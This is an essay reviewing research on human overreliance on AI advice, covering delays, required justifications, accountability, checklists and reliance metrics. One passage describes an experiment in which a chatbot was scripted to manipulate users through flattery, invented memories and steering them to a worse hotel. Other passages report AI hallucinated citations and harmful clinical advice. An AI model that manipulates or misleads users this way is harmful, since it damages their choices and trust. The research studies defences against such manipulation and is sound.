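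People may expect a chatbot to need time for harder work, such as drafting text or giving advice. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did such tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Trust ratings, workload, and how often people sent prompts and copied answers didn't differ significantly between the delays.

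A delay can therefore make a chatbot's answers seem at least slightly better. We can't tell from the experiment whether a delay also makes people accept more wrong answers, because the tasks had no correct answers. Participants' accounts give some reason for concern. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while only five described using the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions. Others thought their internet connection might have failed.

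Showing an answer instantly can make it seem worse. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which usually appeared within about a second, while new answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them. Among the 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, excluding ties. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often.

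When an answer was already appearing gradually, a longer wait didn't make it more popular. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. People may favor an answer because they see it being written, or because they find gradual text easier to read. Neither explanation implies that a blank 20-second wait would have the same effect.

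A message about what the AI is doing might matter more. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Buell and Norton (2011) in which people valued a travel website more when it displayed its search as they waited than when it gave the same results instantly. The waiting design in the 2021 meal experiment similarly showed a message that the AI was processing the image. A message asking people to work out their own answer would be less likely to make the AI look thorough, and it would be more honest, since the simulated AI had nothing to process. Tan and colleagues likewise recommend telling users when a designer has deliberately slowed responses.

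### Which delay to choose

Delays before the advice have somewhat better support than delays before the decision. Park and colleagues found that people relied more on good algorithms and less on bad ones, which a general increase in suspicion can't explain. The meal experiment adds only weak support because its results don't isolate the effect of the wait. The main evidence for delays before the decision is Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, which was small and compared more time with a tight deadline. In their much larger second experiment, time alone had almost no benefit. None of these researchers compared the two placements directly.

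The delays in these experiments were short. Rastogi and colleagues allowed 10 to 25 seconds per decision, Tan and colleagues made people wait 2 to 20 seconds, and the wait in the meal experiment lasted 30 seconds. Someone can study a picture of a meal in that time but can't read an insurance policy. A delay long enough to read the policy would hold up every claim, including those a clerk can settle at a glance.

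What people do during a delay probably matters more than its length. Park and colleagues' participants often reflected while they waited, but their task was simple enough to think about without guidance. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people couldn't evaluate an answer that hadn't arrived, and few used the time at all. In the medical trial, residents who were told to be thorough took longer but were no more accurate.

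Researchers could separate the effect of time from the effect of a task by making everyone wait 20 seconds and varying only the instructions. One group would get a blank screen, another would write down an answer before seeing the AI's, and a third would look for a mistake in the AI's answer. Tan and colleagues suggest a milder version for educational software, which would ask students during the pause what they expect the answer to include.

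## Written justifications and questions about the advice

A designer can't tell whether an insurance clerk spends a 20-second delay thinking. If she has to write something, the designer can at least read it. Her company could require her to give a written reason for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's suggestion, or to answer a question about it, such as how long the AI assumed a pipe had been leaking. It could also tell her that a supervisor will ask her to defend some of her decisions. A later review doesn't delay any claim, so it counts as a cognitive forcing function only if the screen reminds her of it while she decides.

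### How these demands might work or fail

Suppose the AI suggests refusing a claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks. If the clerk has to give a reason for her decision, she may notice that she doesn't have one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues made people write replies to warnings about a chatbot, partly because they expected writing to expose gaps in people's thinking. They also considered a click weak evidence of reflection.

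A question can lead the clerk to examine a part of the case she would have skipped. If she is asked what the AI has assumed about the leak, she may look at the photographs again and see a burst pipe. Expecting a review raises the stake in the effort-cost inequality, because a wrong decision could embarrass her. Checking is then worth more effort, and she has to check every claim because she doesn't know which ones the supervisor will pick.

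All of these demands can fail. The clerk can paste "agree, policy excludes gradual leaks" into every box. A minimum length would stop one-word answers but not padding. If she has already decided to refuse, she may write a defence of the refusal and become more confident without having checked anything. Writing also takes attention she could have spent on the policy. A question about the leak can distract her from the AI's real mistake, such as misreading the date the policy began.

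Having a supervisor review decisions has a weakness, because the easiest decision to defend may not be the one most likely to be right. If the supervisor trusts the AI, a person can safely justify a decision by saying they followed its advice.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

If a company requires a clerk to give a reason only when she overrides the AI, accepting advice takes less work than rejecting it, so the effort-cost account predicts more overreliance. Requiring reasons only when she accepts the advice would push her towards underreliance. Requiring reasons for only one choice makes sense when that choice is usually a mistake, as in a trial where doctors had to justify prescribing antibiotics for infections that antibiotics rarely help. An AI system's advice is usually right but sometimes wrong, so neither accepting nor rejecting it should be made harder than the other.

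Asking the clerk for a reason whether she accepts or rejects the AI's advice makes the effort more equal, but accepting can still be easier because she can copy the AI's explanation instead of writing her own. The company could reduce this difference by asking her to cite something in the policy or photographs that the AI didn't mention.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues can't show whether asking people to justify accepting or rejecting advice reduces overreliance, because every participant had to give a reason. The 2021 meal experiment can't show this either, because none of its forcing designs asked for reasons. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe it as showing that people overrelied less when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

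### Expecting to defend a decision

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators studied accountability in the 1990s with a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when a gauge left its safe range or the aircraft passed a marker, and told them which button to press. The researchers told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid could be wrong.

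In one experiment with 80 students, a decision aid failed to announce six events that required a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error, which is a form of overreliance. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both types.

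Making people answer for their performance might give them back some of that responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), describing accountability as pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complicated ways. Accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors, according to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis that reviews this research.

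Telling people to check did not work as well. In another simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half of the students, which made no difference to how many wrong instructions they followed. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference either. They followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students whose training also covered omission and commission errors followed 2.59, a significant improvement. Adding a second crew member did not help, so another person's presence apparently does not have the same effect as having to answer to someone.

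Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. But careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often, regardless of what researchers tell them. Pilots are already responsible for passengers' lives, so telling them they were accountable may have added little, and the same could be true of doctors.

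Accountability may help most when automated advice is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in simulated combat. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

The effect also depends on how people become accountable. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) argue that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. In an earlier review, which Wilkins summarises, they found that it usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know their audience. A clerk who refuses a claim and then learns that her decision will be checked can only look for ways to justify it. If she knows that her supervisor likes refusals, she can refuse without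 thinking much about the policy. Employees usually do know their supervisors, so accountability may help less in a workplace than in a laboratory.

The earlier automation experiments had a researcher present as an authority figure. Wilkins removed this figure and had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated player. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and how well they scored, but not in how much work they felt the game required. People may respond to an expected review even when nobody is watching, though this game measured cooperation, not how people handle wrong advice.

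### Turning an explanation into a question

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested questions that an AI system asks about an argument. About 200 people judged whether statements were logically sound. Some received an ordinary explanation from the AI, some a question based on the same kind of information, and some no feedback.

Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression, citing a player who had stabbed another after losing a game. The AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, and a reader who answers "no" has found the flaw in the argument.

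People recognised flawed statements more accurately with questions than with explanations or no feedback. The question about video games nearly gives away the answer, but having to complete the last step of the reasoning still seems to have helped. If people had improved only because the AI pointed them to the flaw, explanations should have helped as much.

However, the experiment tested whether people could find flaws in the statements, not in the AI's own advice. To ask a good question about the video games, the system had to have identified the flaw in the argument. A system that wrongly tells the clerk to refuse a claim hasn't identified its own mistake, so it can't ask such a pointed question about it. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends placing questions beside AI output, based on this research. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire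 and tells designers to test them with the product's intended users.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions that don't require the system to detect its own mistakes. Many AI tools now show a plan, or list of proposed steps, before or alongside the finished work. The researchers asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

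One task was to report to a design team on user reviews of a productivity app. Many reviewers complained that their notes didn't sync or their reminders vanished. The faulty plan included a step to emphasise the positives, and the resulting draft described the app as well received. Another faulty plan, for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting, omitted an essential step. The third, for summarising a news article, included irrelevant steps.

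Participants first rated how close the plan and draft were to ready. They then answered the questions for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, with the chance of a bonus for good feedback. The researchers read the feedback to see whether participants had noticed the error.

The assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and answered a multiple-choice question about the assumptions behind that step. They could also write their own answer. For a step about opening a library notice with an engaging sentence, for example, one option was that members are more likely to read a notice with a clear, appealing start. The what-if group chose the most critical step and wrote a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

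| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Overreliance** | Lowest with assumptions questions, highest with what-if questions; only this difference was significant |
| **Underreliance** | Lowest with assumptions questions, highest with no questions; no significant differences |
| **Noticing whether the work had an error** | Best with assumptions questions, worst with what-if questions; only this difference was significant |
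| **Changing the first rating** | More often with assumptions questions than with what-if questions or none |
| **Overall cognitive load** | No significant differences |
| **Helpfulness of the questions** | Highest for both sets together |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively without increasing cognitive load. The results support choosing the assumptions questions over the what-if questions, but they are weaker evidence for asking questions at all, since no group's overreliance differed significantly from that of people who just clicked "Proceed". Asking both sets of questions had no detectable benefit over asking one.

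A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order of the main results. Accuracy was 33% with assumptions questions, 42% with both sets of questions, 52% with no questions and 58% with what-if questions. People also did better on the tasks with errors in this analysis, but worse on them in the unadjusted results. The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the second analysis. If so, it supports the main results, but the benefit of the assumptions questions remains uncertain until the researchers settle the matter.

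The assumptions questions may have worked better because errors in a plan often rest on a false assumption. For example, a step that tells the AI to emphasise positives is based on the assumption that the design team wants good news, and anyone who reads the task can see that the team doesn't. A what-if question can leave such an error unnoticed. Someone who picks "read and categorise user reviews" as the critical step will correctly conclude that the report would suffer without it, but that conclusion has nothing to do with the faulty step.

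But the two sets of questions also differed in form. GPT-4o helped write assumptions questions for each step, and people could answer them by ticking a box. The what-if questions were the same for every task and required written answers. People may have done better with the assumptions questions because these contained more information or left people more attention for the draft. An experiment that used the same answer format for both would help show whether the type of thinking matters.

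Some evidence suggests that people took the questions seriously. Unlike an item-by-item review, the questions required people to consider only one step's assumptions, but on average they considered those of more than one. The researchers also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks while thinking aloud. The questions often led them to return to source documents they had barely read. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin, then found a step that assumed the AI had information that the source didn't contain.

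People's opinions of the questions didn't closely match the questions' effects. In the large experiment, people gave the highest helpfulness ratings to the two sets together, which had no detectable advantage over either set alone. Ghosh and colleagues also report that people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the difference was not significant. In the interviews, six of the 12 people preferred the assumptions questions and four preferred the what-if questions. One person, who preferred no questions, complained that the what-if questions interrupted their thoughts.

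### A required reply to a warning

The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of writing. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. The chatbot tried to manipulate them ten times in 28 messages, for example by flattering them or claiming to remember the smell of bread. When a separate program detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the conversation.

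One group could dismiss the message, while another had to type a reply before continuing, though any text was accepted. Both groups got the same kind of question, so the required reply was the only planned difference. Two other groups got no warnings but read about manipulation beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations | Flagged the manipulative messages |
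|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| **Briefing beforehand** | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| **Briefing and written example** | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| **Warning during the conversation** | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| **Warning and required reply** | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the plain warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, although the researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. In one case, the chatbot recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with the plain warning. The two groups with warnings did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the required reply did harm. The written example after the briefing made almost no difference.

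People in every group rarely marked messages as manipulative, and 80% of participants never did. The plain warning changed people's choices, but it didn't lead them to mark more messages or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. They may have become a little more cautious without working out what the chatbot was doing. If so, the required reply involved analysis that people didn't need in order to resist the manipulation.

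Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message. That is plausible given how often people were interrupted. For each person, the detector missed about one of the ten scripted manipulations and raised about four false alarms, so people had to reply roughly 13 times in 28 messages. With interruptions that frequent, people might start typing anything just to dismiss the prompt.

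The researchers also suggest that people who had to reply may have talked themselves into following the chatbot. When the chatbot favoured one brand, the required-reply group followed it most often and never flagged the message. The researchers didn't test this difference statistically. People also wrote their replies before they chose, so they could have been defending a preference the chatbot had just given them, but not a decision they had already announced.

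The replies could help to separate these explanations. Many answers such as "ok" would suggest that people treated the box as an obstacle, while longer answers in favour of the chatbot's hotel would suggest rationalisation. A company that asks its clerks for reasons can make the same check by comparing their answers on claims where the AI was wrong with their answers on the rest. If the answers look alike, the clerks are probably not using the box to examine the advice.

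## Checklists for verifying AI-generated work

A written reason suits a decision about one recommendation, but language models also write summaries, reports and programs that contain many claims or steps. Suppose the insurance clerk has an AI tool write a one-page summary of research on whether leak sensors reduce water damage. Of the 15 factual claims in the summary, 13 are right. One of the other two cites a journal article that doesn't exist. The other is that sensors cut insurance claims by 43%, but the cited report gives 34%.

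The "Approve" button covers all 15 claims. If she clicks it, she accepts two errors, and if she discards the page, she loses 13 correct statements. Ibrahim and colleagues note that partly correct answers complicate the measurement of overreliance. Such answers also make overreliance harder to prevent. A 20-second delay doesn't show her where to look, and she could justify her approval by describing a correct paragraph. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, similarly criticizes forcing functions for encouraging reflection without locating the error. Questions about the AI's plan don't fully solve this problem, because a draft based on a sound plan can still contain an invented source.

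### How a verification checklist works

A verification checklist divides the work into items that a person can check separately, gives a source or test for each, and prevents the person from finishing until they have dealt with every item. The table shows four items that the clerk's company might use.

| Item | Finds the false citation? | Finds the wrong figure? | Could she complete it without looking? |
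|---|---|---|---|
| **Tick "I have checked this summary"** | Only if she decides to look up the article | Only if she decides to compare the figures | Yes |
| **Tick "Every cited source exists"** | If she searches for every source | No | Yes |
| **Paste a library catalogue link for each source** | Yes, because the article has no link | No | Only by pasting a link to something else |
| **Fill in each figure from its source, with the summary's figure hidden** | Only if the false article is the source of a figure | Yes, because she will enter 34 instead of 43 | Only by guessing or remembering |

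A ticked box shows only that the reviewer clicked it, but she would struggle to supply links and figures without opening the sources. A program can also compare the figure she enters with the one in the AI's summary and flag a difference, such as 34 versus 43, without determining which is right.

Even a demanding checklist item can fail if it is badly worded. If the form has no way to report that a cited article can't be found, a clerk in a hurry may paste a link to a similar one. A claim can also be wrong even when its figure matches the source, for example if the source gives 34% only for new houses and the AI applies it to all houses.

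Reviewers also have to check each item against a source independent of the AI. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments described some way of verifying an AI's answers. Of these comments, 30% described going back to the same model, for instance to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. A clerk who did this could tick "Every cited source exists" in good faith even if one of the sources did not exist.

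*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested what to show people while they check an AI's answers against a document. Some people had only the document, some also had passages that a search program had picked out, and some had explanations from a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking more efficient, but people given explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. The paper recommends passages for simple checks and suggests that the whole document may make judgements on complex ones more accurate. The clerk's checklist should therefore link each claim to the report itself rather than to an AI's account of it.

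For software, a computer can run some of the checks. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined how language models repair security flaws in AI-written web applications. It found that judging a repair requires running the application, not just reading the repair, to confirm that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. A checklist can block completion until tests confirm both, so a programmer can't complete it just by ticking boxes. But the tests won't catch flaws that nobody thought to test for.

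### Missing information

Suppose the report on leak sensors also says that many of them stopped working within two years, but the AI's summary leaves this out. None of the four items would reveal the omission, because they all start from claims in the summary.

AI reviewers struggle with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. All seven errors that no system found were omissions.

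*For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, says that people may find omissions particularly difficult to notice because they have to recognise what isn't there. In a case from *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a clinician at a rehabilitation unit received an AI-generated discharge summary that listed a patient's new medications but omitted the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. Every statement in such a summary could be correct, so a claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong.

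To catch omissions, a checklist needs items that come from outside the AI's text. A hospital could require a reason for every new drug, and the clerk's company could require a sentence on the sensors' failures. Diagnostic checklists that name possible diseases work similarly. But a checklist can cover only the omissions its designer anticipated.

### Evidence on AI-generated work

There is almost no direct evidence that verification checklists help people catch errors in AI-generated work. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to review such work with or without a mandatory checklist, whether in medicine, law, programming or education.

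Some medical projects have used similar forms, but to measure the AI's errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors completed a form covering four types of error for 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* describes a plan for doctors to record seven types of error, including omissions, in every AI-generated discharge document. The planned study is observational, so it won't show whether the form helps doctors find more errors. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models* tested a checklist, but gave it to the AI models instead of people.

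In law, *Citation roulette* (2026) recommends a four-step checking routine. It reports that by June 2026 a public database listed about 1,600 court decisions in which someone had relied on material invented by AI. That count shows a need for checking, but not that the routine works. Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026), in *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, describe an experiment that would record whether people verify an AI-written literature review with fabricated citations. The experiment would vary time pressure and people's ability to verify, but not whether they have a checklist.

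Ordinary review of AI drafts misses errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't adequately deal with the errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from clinics in Kenya. The AI made harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 such recommendations appeared in the final records.

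Ordinary review can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A fair test of a checklist would therefore compare it with ordinary review rather than with no review.

Official guidance often leaves the method of review open. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes, found that the documents rely on verification but share no single definition of it. One asks clinicians to confirm that the information is true, accurate and complete. On a form, that would resemble the clerk's first tick box, which she could tick without opening a source.

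### An experiment with invented answers

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested other forcing designs on AI-written text. The researchers had 34 employees of their own company answer eight questions about staff benefits and policies, such as how to book a hotel for a private trip. Each question came with a reference document and an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained hallucinations, here meaning plausible statements that the document didn't support.

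One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's draft, and another had to read the document before seeing the full task. A third group saw highlights on sentences in the document that resembled the draft. These highlights were an aid rather than a forcing function. Everyone used their group's design for half the questions and an ordinary interface for the rest.

The researchers scored the final replies on six yes-or-no questions about their accuracy, completeness and use of the document. Replies scored 5.77 on average when the AI's draft was right and 4.34 when it contained a hallucination. None of the designs significantly reduced this gap.

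The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit, however, because people rarely used the hallucinated text. They used the AI's text in about 92% of tasks with accurate drafts but only 13% (about 18 of 136) of those with hallucinations. The gap in quality may also have arisen because the hallucinations always appeared with the same four questions, which could have been harder, and because people who rejected a bad draft had to write a reply without one.

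The replies do show a problem that a choice between accepting and rejecting advice can't capture. When the AI wrongly said that an employee could use the company credit card for a private hotel stay, one person kept that sentence and added the correct rule, which requires a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. Checking only whether the reply includes the correct rule would miss this mistake, but a checklist item requiring a supporting passage for every sentence would be more likely to catch it.

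Writing their own answer before seeing the AI's didn't always protect people from its mistakes either. One participant replied that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's hallucinated answer and adopted most of it. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people who found writing first too laborious relied more on the AI when they didn't have to write first. On questions with the ordinary interface, the writing group used the AI's text 61% of the time and the highlighting group 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

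One participant complained that the highlights almost never marked the part of the document with the answer. If a checklist automatically picks a passage for each item, a clerk who checks only that passage could miss a sentence elsewhere that contradicts the AI.

### Surgical checklists

Surgery offers much more evidence on how checklists work in practice. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) studied the use of a new 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals that adopted checklists around the time the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used checklists.

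| | International study, 2009 | Ontario study, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the study, before and after** | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| **Deaths, before and after** | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| **Complications, before and after** | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Both improvements were statistically significant in the international study, but neither was in Ontario. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one as large as in the international study.

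One possible reason is that the hospitals used the lists differently. In the international study, surgical teams confirmed the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. Each hospital had a local project leader and learned where its existing care fell short. Researchers also recorded whether staff took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. Staff took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards, so the list changed what they did, although they still often missed a step.

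In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but those reports don't show how carefully staff used it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial on the results by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health. The province didn't require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced the list with some special programme or teaching, so a complete lack of training can't explain the result.

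Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist but didn't fall among those with a partial one. Much of this difference may come from differences between the patients, since staff may have less time for a checklist in an emergency, when a patient is already more likely to die.

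Other factors could also explain why the two larger studies had different results. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use a checklist. Ontario's patients had a lower risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and staff in the international study may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Some doctors who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada criticised the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

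Still, the surgical studies give companies a good reason not to judge a checklist by how often people complete it. Self-reports about checking AI output have the same weakness. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the Americans who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, but a survey can't show how well they checked.

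A company could test its checklist by planting a false citation and a wrong figure in some of the practice summaries its clerks review. It could randomly assign half the clerks to use the checklist and have the rest review the summaries as usual, then compare how many errors each group found and how many correct claims each group wrongly changed. If clerks completed every item and still approved the false citation, the company would know they were ticking boxes without checking the sources.

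## Better discrimination or only less reliance

A clerk can find more errors just by doubting everything, so a study should also count the correct claims that clerks wrongly change. Every test of a forcing function has this problem. Researchers need to measure how people treat correct advice too, but often they don't. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

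### Two clerks with the same overreliance

The basic measures are two rates:

Overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

Underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose two insurance clerks, Maya and Tom, each decide whether to pay or refuse 100 claims. The AI's advice is right on 80 claims and wrong on 20. At first, both clerks accept 72 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones. Their company then adds a forcing function.

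| | Both clerks before | Maya after | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted (of 80)** | 72 | 72 | 56 |
| **Wrong advice accepted (of 20)** | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| **Overreliance rate** | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| **Underreliance rate** | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| **Right decisions (of 100)** | 78 | 84 | 68 |

Forcing worked equally well for both clerks if we measure only overreliance. But Maya now gets six more claims right, and Tom gets ten fewer. Tom would do better by accepting every AI recommendation, which would give him 80 correct decisions.

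Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, describes the difference between better discrimination and less reliance. For example, a clerk might form an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accept those that seem sound enough to pass a threshold. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. Response bias is how strict the threshold is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the same theory to people who work with automated classifiers.

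If *H* is the share of right advice a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *c* means a stricter threshold for accepting advice. Both clerks start with a *d′* of about 0.8 and a *c* of −0.9. Maya's *d′* rises to 1.5. Tom's stays at about 0.8 while his *c* rises to −0.1, so he judges advice no better than before but is less willing to accept it.

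Subtracting *F* from *H* is simpler than calculating *d′* but can mislead. Tom's gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30, although his sensitivity has hardly changed. But *d′* assumes that impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal curves with equal spread, and it can also mislead when they don't.

### Counting only disagreements

The two basic rates count a person as accepting advice even when they would have given the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a first answer and count only cases in which the AI disagrees with it. They use two ratios:

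Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that people correct after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that people keep after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these ratios alongside the "switch fraction", the share of all disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer. The switch fraction doesn't measure whether they were right to do so.

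Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was correct for half of the reviews. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Answer only | Answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative AI reliance** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 71.9% | 69.5% |
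| **Final accuracy** | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The researchers took the answer-only group's self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because when the AI disagreed with them, people in this group switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%). They kept most of their right answers because they usually stayed with their own answer, whether or not it was right.

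With highlighted words, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, which looks like slightly better discrimination. Only the rise in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and it barely reached significance. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone.

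Schemmer and colleagues also point out that nobody can recognise errors that follow no detectable pattern. If all of an AI system's errors are like that, people do best by always following either their own judgement or the AI's, whichever is more accurate on average. Forcing them to examine each case would then bring no benefit.

### Measuring the loss

A person can rely on AI too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much each problem worsens decisions.

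Suppose a clerk and an AI disagree on 20 claims, and the AI is right on 12 of them and the clerk on eight. Always following the AI would give 12 right decisions. Perfect judgement about when to follow it would give 20, so good judgement can add at most eight. The clerk follows the AI on ten claims, and it is right on eight of them. She keeps her own answer on the other ten and is right on six, which gives her 14 right decisions in all.

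Anyone who follows the AI only ten times must reject at least two of its 12 right answers, so the best possible result at that rate is 18. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the eight decisions that good judgement could add:

Reliance loss = (20 − 18) ÷ 8 = 25%

Discrimination loss = (18 − 14) ÷ 8 = 50%

This clerk loses more by following the AI on the wrong claims than by following it too seldom.

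Guo and colleagues applied these measures to an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This common forcing design therefore brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

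In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law school admission test, people relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. A forcing function that only made them reject more advice would have improved their performance very little.

The size of these losses depends on how well an ideal person could have judged each case. Guo and colleagues mainly used a standard that in effect treats every AI mistake as detectable, which inflates the discrimination loss, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one.

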